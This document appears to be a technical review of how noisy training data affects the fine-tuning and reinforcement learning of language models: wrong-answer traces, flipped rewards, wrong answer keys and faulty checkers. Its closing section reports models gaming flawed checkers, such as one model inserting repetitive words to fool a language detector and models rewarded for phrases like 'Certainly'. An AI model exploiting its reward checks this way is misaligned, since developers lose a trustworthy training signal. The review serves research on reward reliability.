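*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces from a stronger reasoning model, then damaged the traces in different ways. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

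| Traces used for SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| 67% of steps swapped for steps from other traces | 52.0 |

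A model trained only on traces with wrong answers gained about two thirds as much as one trained on traces with correct answers. Most of the 3.2-point gap between the two models comes from the 2024 AIME, a benchmark of 30 problems, where their scores differed by three problems. Disrupting the order of the steps in a trace did much more harm than changing the digits within them. Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters and the content of its steps has little effect.

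*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, also from 2025, found a similar result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after training only on a smaller model's reasoning traces with wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.3% with wrong-answer traces and 53.5% with right-answer ones.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that training on a model's wrong-answer traces could give better results than training on correct solutions written by people. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% after training on human solutions, 19% on wrong-answer traces and 23% on right-answer traces. The researchers attribute this to model-written text being closer to what the trained model would write itself. In support of this explanation, they found that having a larger model paraphrase the human solutions raised the score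 from 17% to 20%.

The comparison with human solutions therefore varies style as well as correctness. Comparing right-answer and wrong-answer traces from the same model isolates correctness better. In that comparison, training on right-answer traces gave better results on MATH, on programming and on Countdown, a number puzzle. It gave slightly worse results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where Gemma-2-2B scored 38% with right-answer traces and 40% with wrong-answer traces. The wrong-answer traces in that test came only from problems that the larger model sometimes got wrong, so they may have covered harder material.

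A wrong final answer also doesn't reliably mean that the reasoning behind it is bad. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer traces from one model and found only minor faults in six of them. They found fundamental faults in four of ten right-answer traces.

### Which errors do harm

Wrong content does little damage while the right content remains the most common. In the digit experiment, a random replacement matches the original digit one time in ten, so with 70% of digits replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7%. With all digits replaced, each appears 10% of the time and the traces hold no information about the arithmetic. 90% of the digits are then wrong, which is the (K − 1)/K limit for ten digits, and the score fell to 2.7, compared with the original model's 56.7. Those traces kept the original order of steps, so structure alone is not enough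 to preserve the score.

It also matters whether an error spreads. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) distinguishes static noise, which alters a finished trace in places, from dynamic noise, which enters during the calculation and affects every later step. In a solution to 17 × 6, a static error might misprint 7 × 6 as 52 but still add 60 + 42 to get 102. A dynamic error would carry the 52 forward and end at 112. Fine-tuned models tolerated high levels of static noise but struggled with lower levels of dynamic noise. A static error leaves the surrounding steps and the final answer correct, so most of the tokens are still correct training targets. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against treating traces as a model's thoughts, describes an extreme case in which wrong traces paired with correct final answers gave better results than correct traces.

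Fine-tuning on traces that are wrong throughout substantially harms performance. Chandra and colleagues mixed right-answer traces with model-written solutions containing invented formulas and false lemmas. As the flawed share rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, Gemma-2-2B's best score on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The model had scored 12% before any fine-tuning, so training with 75% flawed traces gave no improvement, and training with only flawed traces made it worse. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) also found a clear loss on reading comprehension when Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on traces that led to wrong answers.

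Which examples are wrong can matter as much as how many. In the 2026 analysis, GPT-2 scored 75.5% on sentiment when researchers flipped labels selected for their influence on the model, and 82.3% when they flipped the same number at random. The same paper cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, coped with artificial label noise but lost much more accuracy when the errors depended on the text, as human mistakes often do. Random corruption may therefore understate the harm from a real dataset's errors.

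Finally, the damage from wrong examples depends on what the model needs to learn from them. Li and colleagues' model could already solve many of the problems, and the traces mainly taught it to work at greater length and check itself. Its average response on one benchmark grew from 684 tokens to 3,972. A trace can demonstrate that habit even if its answer is wrong. Countdown requires an exact sequence of operations that reaches a target number, and before fine-tuning, Chandra and colleagues' models solved none of these problems without examples in the prompt. Training on traces with right answers raised their accuracy to 34–38%, about twice the 16–21% they reached with wrong-answer traces.

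## Random reward errors: the averaging argument and its tests

The chance of a random reward error depends only on whether the answer is right. Such errors can mislead training on any single rollout, but over many rollouts right answers still receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, as long as J is above zero. In theory, RL can learn from that difference however small it is. Experiments with deliberately flipped rewards mostly confirm the direction of this prediction, but they disagree widely about how much the noise reduces accuracy.

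### The averaging argument

Let r be the correct reward, 1 or 0, and r̃ the reward that the checker actually gives. A wrong answer earns FPR on average and a right answer earns TPR, which equals FPR + J. One formula covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r] = FPR + J r

Every answer receives the constant FPR, so subtracting the baseline removes it and leaves J times the clean advantage. The policy gradient weights each answer by its advantage, so the expected gradient is also J times the clean one, which makes it shorter but leaves its direction unchanged.

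In the toy model of 17 × 6, 42% of replies were right. With clean rewards the baseline is 0.42, so right replies have an advantage of 0.58 and wrong ones −0.42. If the checker flips 40% of rewards, right replies earn 0.6 on average, wrong ones earn 0.4, and the baseline is 0.484. The average advantages become 0.116 and −0.084. These are one fifth of the clean values, which matches J = 0.2.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove this result for Dr. GRPO. In ordinary GRPO, noise also changes the standard deviation that divides the advantages. The factor is then

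J × σ / σ̃

where σ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards and σ̃ that of the noisy ones. With 40% flips, the factor is 0.2 for a model that is right half the time, but only 0.12 for one that is right 10% or 90% of the time. The factor has the same sign as J, so the division never reverses the direction.

The calculation is even simpler when the checker flips all the rewards in a group together, which turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

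(1 − p) A + p (−A) = (1 − 2p) A

At a flip rate of 40%, the factor is again 0.2, this time regardless of the model's accuracy. Plesner and colleagues, who derive this result, note that it holds for this kind of flip but not for faulty checkers in general.

### From one step to the final accuracy

Rad and colleagues turned the argument into an equation for a whole training run. If w is the share of wrong answers to a question, then in the simplest version of their model

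dw/dt = −η (J / σ̃) w² (1 − w)²

Here t is training time and η is the step size. J/σ̃ is the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers. One factor of w(1 − w) is there because a comparison needs both kinds of answer. The other is there because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's scores change. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines what happens:

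- If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards 0.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change.
- If J is below zero, the share of wrong answers grows towards 1.

The equation assumes very large groups and small steps. The model must also sometimes answer correctly, because if the share of wrong answers is exactly 1, it never changes.

Noise affects only the speed of training here, but it can slow training considerably. Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that training takes 1/J times as long, which would be five times at J = 0.2. Solving their equation with each reward flipped separately with 40% probability gives a larger slowdown. Going from 50% wrong answers to 10% takes about six times as many steps as with clean rewards, and going from 10% to 1% takes about 16 times as many. Late in a clean run, the rewards are nearly unanimous, so GRPO divides by a small standard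 deviation, which enlarges the advantages. Noise keeps the standard deviation near 0.5, which removes this boost.

### Maximising and matching

SFT does not tend towards full accuracy as RL does, because it matches its labels instead of maximising a score. When 40% of the labels are wrong, a model that fits them perfectly also gives wrong answers 40% of the time under ordinary sampling. In RL with 40% of rewards flipped, the right answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. A policy that gave the right answer 60% of the time would average 0.52, while one that always gave it would average 0.6, so RL keeps moving towards 100% accuracy. If the average rewards were 0.51 and 0.49, RL would reach the same accuracy, but much more slowly.

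A sampling temperature near zero would also make the SFT model give the right answer every time, but RL makes this selection during training.

When the training signal favours wrong answers on average, maximising it does more harm than matching it. An SFT model that matches its labels still gives the right answer 40% of the time when 60% of them are wrong. In RL, flipping 60% of the rewards makes J −0.2, and training moves the model towards never giving the right answer.

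With a KL penalty, RL falls somewhere between matching and maximising. If β is the weight of the penalty and training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). For a model that starts at 30% accuracy with β = 0.2, the final accuracy is 98% with clean rewards but only 54% at J = 0.2, and more training would not close that gap. El Mansouri et al. and Rad et al. both prove that, with a KL penalty, noise lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed. But the size of the effect depends heavily on β. With β = 0.01, which El Mansouri et al. used in their experiments, the same formula gives over 99.99% even at J = 0.2.

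### How much more training a weak signal needs

Each training step has an intended part, which comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, and a random part, which depends on which rollouts and reward flips happen to be in the batch. At J = 0.2, the intended part is a fifth of the size it would be with clean rewards, while the random part stays about the same.

Taking five times as many steps covers the same intended distance as the clean run, but the random part grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it ends up √5, or about 2.2, times as large. To cover the distance with no extra randomness, a developer would have to make each step a fifth as large and take 25 times as many. In general, the number of steps has to be multiplied by 1/J², which is about 2.8 at 20% flips and 100 at 45%.

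### Flipping whole questions

Lv and colleagues found far less harm from flipped rewards than the 25-fold figure implies. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, the older clipped method, in which a second network called a critic predicts the reward and supplies the baseline. They used batches of 128, four rollouts per question and no KL penalty, and when they flipped a question's rewards, they flipped them for all four rollouts. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, flipping 40% of questions lowered the best score during training from 75.85% to 72.02%. Their plots stop at 150 steps, by which point the scores had levelled off. On two harder tests the scores fluctuated more, and a run with 20% flips peaked higher than the clean run.

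When 50% of rewards were flipped, making J zero, training failed. Lv and colleagues call this a collapse, while Gupta and Joshi interpret it as a failure to learn, as the theory predicts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit the theory less well. The model did poorly even with clean rewards, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

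Plesner and colleagues ran a similar test on programming, with several runs at each noise level. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on 90 others. The score is the average share of unit tests passed, with a penalty for answers that contain no code block. Before training, the model scored 0.487. The table averages evaluations at two fixed points near the end of training, to avoid picking each run's best score.

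| Groups flipped | J | Runs | Score | Difference from clean (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

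With up to 30% noise, the results are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about four points. The intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test problems, so the real uncertainty is larger. At 40% noise the loss is clear, though the model still made about 80% of the gain it made with clean rewards. We would expect this pattern if noise slows learning in a run of fixed length. The delay barely lowers the final score as long as the run is long enough to make up for it, but beyond that point the loss grows quickly.

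The runs at 50% noise differed greatly. Their best scores during training averaged 0.599, above the starting score, even though the test results carried no information. Plesner and colleagues never flipped the penalty for a missing code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers. Some of the gain at lower noise levels may therefore come from better formatting.

They also tried difficult multiple-choice science questions, using an algorithm related to GRPO. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to a peak of 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of rewards flipped, in one run each.

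### Why the slowdown was so small

Lv and colleagues suggest that rollouts with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does little harm. They argue that without this reasoning, performance would have fallen, or learning would at least have slowed. The averaging argument predicts learning even if these rollouts are worthless, so the high final score doesn't support their explanation. The speed of learning is better evidence for it, but that could have several other causes.

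Some of what the model learns applies to every question, such as writing out the working or putting the answer in the right place. Suppose a batch holds 128 questions and 40% of them have flipped rewards. On average, the rewards for 77 questions push the model towards the right shared habit and those for 51 push it away. The majority push in the right direction in about 99% of batches. The errors therefore largely cancel out within a batch, before the model is updated.

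The optimiser can restore some of the lost speed. Adam, which Plesner and colleagues used, divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so if flips shrink the gradient of the whole batch, Adam enlarges the step again. Plesner and colleagues cite this rescaling as a reason why a smaller expected gradient need not change the model proportionally less. Adam also enlarges the remaining noise, but a large clean batch may have had more signal than training needed. Normalising the advantages has a similar effect, since it fixes their overall size whatever the noise level, but it too enlarges the noise.

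The model may also have had little to learn. Rewarding Qwen-2.5-7B for certain phrases, without checking its answers, raised its score from 5% to a peak of 70.21%. With such a strong prior, most of the gain needs hardly any information about correctness. Contamination could add to the effect. Gupta and Joshi report that a mathematics model from the same family reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

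Llama's failure in Lv and colleagues' experiments favours an explanation based on the model's prior or on contamination, because batch averaging and rescaled updates should help any model. But in Plesner and colleagues' programming experiments, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at about the same level with noisy rewards as with clean ones. Its best score was 0.658 with clean rewards and between 0.643 and 0.678 with flipped groups. Each noisy figure comes from one run, and scores in all the runs, clean and noisy, later fell well below their peaks.

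### Flipping each rollout separately

Rad and colleagues tested their equation by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems, deciding independently for each rollout whether to flip its reward. They used eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and stopped every run after 1,410 steps. The table gives single-try accuracy on 594 other problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model scored 12.8%.

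| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Final accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time, and the gains were roughly proportional to J. But no noisy run caught up with the clean one, so the experiment supports the "rate" part of "rate, not fate" without showing whether noisy runs would eventually reach the same result. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about what longer training would do.

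The fall at J = −0.1 is much faster than the equation predicts. A J so close to zero should cause only a slow drift, and the last right answers should be the slowest to disappear. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically receive a reward of 0. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy. They trained small models for ten passes through the data with Dr. GRPO, using five rollouts per question, a KL penalty and no clipping. The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, including for runs with a noise correction explained later in this section.

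| False positives / false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

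The largest loss is 30.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B at J = 0.1. On the harder MATH benchmark, at J = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2. A Llama model losing the least is evidence against Lv and colleagues' belief that tolerance of noise comes with strong reasoning ability, though its loss may be small only because training had little to add. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed random seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

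### Do separate flips do more harm?

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought flipping single rollouts would hardly count as noise. They argued that the signal only becomes sparser if some of the right answers to a question still earn a reward. They didn't test this, but Plesner and colleagues found signs of the opposite when they compared four ways of flipping 10% of test results. The four ways differ in which results flip together, and the table gives the final scores for each.

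| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all rollouts | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all rollouts | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Both models did better when the flip applied to every rollout in the group, although most of the figures come from one or two runs. The expected reward is the same in all four cases, so by the simple averaging argument there should be no difference. Plesner and colleagues attribute the difference to normalisation, which acts on each group of rewards after the flips.

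The two positions are easier to reconcile when mixed groups are considered separately from unanimous ones. Suppose a group has 16 rollouts, half of them right, and the flip rate is 40%. If the rewards flip independently, the errors partly cancel, so right answers receive more rewards than wrong ones 72% of the time and fewer only 14% of the time. If the whole group flips together, the signal is reversed 40% of the time. Lv and colleagues are therefore correct in this case that independent flips are milder.

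In unanimous groups, where the answers are all right or all wrong, flipping rewards separately disrupts training more than flipping the whole group, which keeps the rewards equal and so produces no gradient. If all 16 answers are right and each reward has only a 10% chance of being flipped, about 81% of groups will contain at least one answer marked wrong, and training will make that answer less likely even though it is correct. These updates cancel on average, but they add randomness on questions where training with accurate rewards would not change the model. By the end of training, the programming models passed nearly 90% of tests, so many of their groups were probably close to unanimous.

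### False positives and false negatives at the same J

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points with 70% false positives and by 3.2 points with 70% false negatives. The paper connects this result to its formulas for the late stage of training, but under those formulas false negatives do more damage, because the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t² without them and only 1/t with them.

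The early stage of training offers a better explanation. At the start, 12.8% of the model's answers were right. If the only errors are false negatives, few rollouts earn a reward, but every rewarded one is right. With 70% false positives, about 74% of rollouts earn a reward, and only 17% of those are right. J/σ̃ is 1.56 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, so learning should start more than twice as fast with false negatives. The advantage should reverse as the model becomes mostly right, so false positives may do more harm than false negatives mainly on hard tasks.

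Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design cannot show which type of error does more harm. For each group, they made one random draw for false positives and one for false negatives, and applied the results to the whole group. If both errors occur, all the advantages change sign. If only one occurs, all the rewards become equal and the gradient vanishes. Swapping the two rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged. False positives are dangerous for a different reason when a model can learn to trigger them, and random flips don't capture this.

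### Clipping and fixed budgets

The averaging argument describes the first step on a new batch of rollouts. If training takes several steps on the same batch, clipping begins to block some updates, at different points for increases and decreases. Flipped and unflipped rewards then no longer combine into a simple multiple of the clean update. Plesner and colleagues show that this adds a term that pulls probabilities back towards the range that clipping allows. Rad and colleagues calculate that the effect is negligible when steps are small.

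Clipping may protect against noise in practice. In a short test by El Mansouri and colleagues on Llama-3.2-1B, standard clipping raised the accuracy of the uncorrected noisy runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. Some of the large losses in their main experiments may therefore come from training without clipping. However, clipping might help clean runs just as much, and the test didn't include any.

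Whether longer or larger runs would remove the losses is uncertain. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, adding false positives and false negatives and increasing the number of rollouts per question. The accuracy gap persisted despite substantially more computation. This counts against the idea that more computation can make up for the noise, but adding rollouts is not equivalent to adding steps. Larger groups reduce the random part of each step without restoring the intended part, which remains J times its noise-free size when training only subtracts the mean. The averaging argument therefore also implies that a gap would remain in a run with the same number of steps.

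### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards so that their average is correct. El Mansouri and colleagues take the formula from earlier work on noisy labels:

r̂ = (r̃ − FPR) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, so a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a right answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with error-free rewards.

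GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, or replace GRPO's divisor with an estimate of the clean standard deviation. In one test with GRPO, the adjusted divisor raised Qwen3-0.6B from 75.7% to 77.9%, close to the 78.4% reached with clean rewards, while correcting the rewards alone did not help.

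The correction does not identify which rewards are wrong. In Dr. GRPO, with one pair of error rates for all questions, it multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so it enlarges the noise as much as the signal. An optimiser like Adam removes most of a constant factor, so the main remaining change is a relatively weaker KL penalty. This makes some of the reported gains hard to explain. With mild noise, for example, Llama-3.2-1B scored about 71% after corrected training, five points higher than with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, but the gain could also be due to chance.

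*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai and colleagues) compares two corrections. The backward correction inverts the effect of the errors on the reward, as in the formula above, and needs both error rates. The forward correction changes the weight of each rollout in the gradient and needs only the false negative rate (FNR). One rate can be enough if each rewarded rollout has a weight of FNR and each rejected one has a weight of FNR − 1. With the same error rates as before, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a right answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, training therefore gives right answers no direct push and pushes wrong ones down, whatever the false positive rate, provided J is positive.

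Cai and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to test what happens when the estimated noise rates are wrong. The backward correction still worked well when they underestimated the noise, but got worse as they overestimated it. For example, guessing 30% and 40% when the true rates are 10% and 20% means dividing by 0.3 instead of 0.7, which more than doubles every advantage. The forward correction was much less sensitive to such mistakes. Both corrections also helped when the errors depended on the format of the answer, which the theory doesn't cover. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction scored 31.2 in that case, compared with 20.4 without correction.

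Someone still has to measure the error rates. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues estimated false negatives during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small checking model, and that the gains with real checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training data and scored right answers and deliberately altered ones. With 747 of each, their bound on the relative error in J was 18% for one reward model and about 24% for another. By their formula, the number of examples needed grows with 1/J², so estimating a J of 0.2 to within 20% would take about 5,500 of each kind.

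Error rates measured on such examples may also differ from those on the model's own answers. In these tests, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM had 2% false positives and 39% false negatives, giving a J of 0.59. The other reward model had a lower J of 0.46, but training with it gave better uncorrected results in every comparison. For instance, Llama-3.2-1B scored 64.0% when trained with it and 52.5% when trained with AceMath. The correction raised these scores to 68.5% and 59.2%.

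Both corrections assume one error rate for all right answers and one for all wrong answers. Incorrect answer keys break this assumption. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as answer keys, the forward correction failed even though it used the true error rates.

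## Wrong answer keys and errors that training can learn

Averaging removes an error only if it varies between rollouts, and a wrong answer key is the same for all of them. Suppose the key for 17 × 6 lists 112, which the toy model of the first section gives 25% of the time. On every pass through the data, rollouts ending in 112 earn a reward of 1 and rollouts ending in 102, the correct answer, earn 0. Drawing more rollouts makes the training updates less noisy, but they still favour 112.

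The checker's error rates also change as the model learns. At the start, 112 makes up 25 of the 58 percentage points of wrong answers, so the false positive rate is 0.43. The checker rewards no right answers, so J is −0.43. As 112 becomes more common, the false positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards −1. With random flips, both error rates stay the same as the model changes, which is why Rad and colleagues could predict the direction of training from the sign of J.

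A faulty checker can do more harm than a wrong answer key. A wrong key affects training on one question, but a checker that rewards a particular phrase or format encourages the same habit on every question.

### Answer keys that are really wrong

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys taken from the model's own wrong answers. They reported that its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of the accuracy reached by training on correct keys. Zhu and Kang set out to test this result.

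Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the comparison program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem and compared the keys with those answers, using a program and a language model as judge. They corrected the judge's instructions until a fresh sample of 100 showed no mistakes. This is the recheck that removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems.

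When trained with only wrong answer keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct keys, 10.0 points lower on the AIME competition, and 8.5 points lower on the AMC, an easier competition. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so it apparently learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the format.

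Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier, milder result to correct keys in the old dataset. Their own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Accuracy in their experiments fell by about one point for every 10% of keys that were wrong. If the relationship is roughly linear, having 16.4% of keys correct would raise accuracy by less than two points, but the two studies differ by about four. Other differences in the training set-up probably account for the rest.

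Random keys did far more damage. When each key was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. Each batch held 64 questions with 16 rollouts each, so if every rollout ended in a whole number in that range, only about one per batch would match its key. But GRPO gives a lone match among 16 rollouts an advantage of 3.87. The resulting updates carry no information about mathematics and favour whole numbers over fractions and formulas, and the run had no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point. By contrast, Yang and colleagues used wrong keys that the model was unlikely to write, and their model still improved when 90% of the keys were wrong.

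### More wrong keys, lower accuracy

Zhu and Kang also mixed right and wrong answer keys in different proportions. They found that benchmark scores fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, and concluded that no level of noise is safe. The 1.5-point drop with 10% wrong keys is weak evidence on its own, because the largest benchmark has only 500 questions and a difference that small could easily be chance. The steady trend across all the proportions is more convincing.

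The responses also became shorter. On AIME, the average length fell from 1,343 tokens with correct keys to 932 with wrong ones. Zhu and Kang interpret this as a loss of careful reasoning, though a shorter solution isn't necessarily worse.

The pass@k results are more informative because they show whether the model can still find right answers when given several tries. The model trained on wrong keys did better than the untrained model with a single try, but worse with several, by up to 6.1 points. Training had made its usual answer slightly better but had also removed some right answers that it used to find occasionally. The model trained on correct keys did best at every number of tries.

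### Rewarding a model's habitual mistakes

The wrong keys were the model's own errors, which it already gave often. Zhu and Kang propose that this is why it earned far more reward on them than on correct keys. Its answers also became less varied, with entropy, a measure of spread, 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make, makes them more often, and samples fewer alternatives that could earn a reward for being right.

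This account fits both the fall in pass@k and the time course, since accuracy with wrong keys peaked at around step 200 of 600 and then declined. Zhu and Kang did not compare habitual mistakes with equally wrong answers that the model gives less often, so their experiment can't show how much the habit itself contributes. Yang and colleagues came closer by comparing wrong labels within and beyond the model's reach, and found that the reachable labels did more harm at every noise level.

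If the loop is the problem, changing how the updates are calculated shouldn't help much, and it didn't. Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to GRPO with 50% wrong keys:

- Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation.
- TIS, which corrects for small differences between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them.
- DAPO, which discards groups with equal rewards and lets probabilities rise further before clipping.
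- SAPO, which replaces the fixed clipping limits with softer ones.
- The forward correction described in the previous section, with the true noise rate supplied.

None of them beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys. DAPO failed because it discards only groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. When no rollout matches a wrong key, the group already gives no gradient, so discarding it changes little. DAPO keeps the misleading groups, in which some rollouts match the wrong key.

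Yang and colleagues also found that older methods for noisy labels gave little or no improvement. With 50% reachable wrong labels, ordinary GRPO averaged 35.5 on their mathematics benchmarks. A penalty on overconfidence raised this to 36.6, while label smoothing, which softens the targets, lowered it to 35.1. Small-loss selection, which trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, did worst, scoring 18.1 against the untrained model's 24.8. In ordinary classification a low loss often indicates a correct label, but in GRPO it often means that all the rollouts got the same reward.

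Their method of repairing labels, described earlier, did help, because it corrects the keys instead of adjusting the updates. More than 90% of the answers it selected were correct, and it still gained 3.6 points when they increased the training set from 800 problems to 4,000. But the method replaces keys with the model's most common answer, so it can't correct a wrong key that already matches that answer, which is the case where Zhu and Kang's problem is worst.

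### Human errors in database queries

Errors in the answer keys of real datasets are mostly human mistakes, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. The reward compares the result of the model's query with that of a reference query. They reviewed 600 training examples, with one author proposing corrections and another checking each one, and found errors in 372 (62%).

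They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Two were Qwen models and the others were DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B. On a test set with corrected references, the models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected version. With the forward correction, the models were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected version.

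This experiment is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment for anyone deciding whether to clean a dataset, because it uses natural errors, much larger models and several model families. It reveals less about the mechanism, because it doesn't separate two effects of a faulty reference query. Such a query mostly makes the checker reject correct queries, and it makes the checker reward a wrong query only when that query returns the same wrong result. Database questions are also often ambiguous, so part of the gain from corrected examples may come from learning the corrected test set's conventions.

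### Delay, plateau and collapse

To see how an error develops during training, researchers need to know the correct reward for every rollout. Egashira and colleagues therefore chose a task with exact answers, adding and subtracting decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built specific faults into an accurate checker. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO for 500 steps, using each question only once.

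The table gives pass@1 on 500 new questions. Each fault applies on top of an otherwise accurate checker.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
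| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors make the model learn more slowly but that it reaches a similar final level. "Similar" is too strong for OLMo with half of its right answers rejected, which was still 13.5 points behind when training stopped.

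Systematic false negatives also only delayed learning. When the checker rejected a common way of writing formulas, the models stopped writing them that way and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, although the checker had rejected nearly all correct answers at the start.

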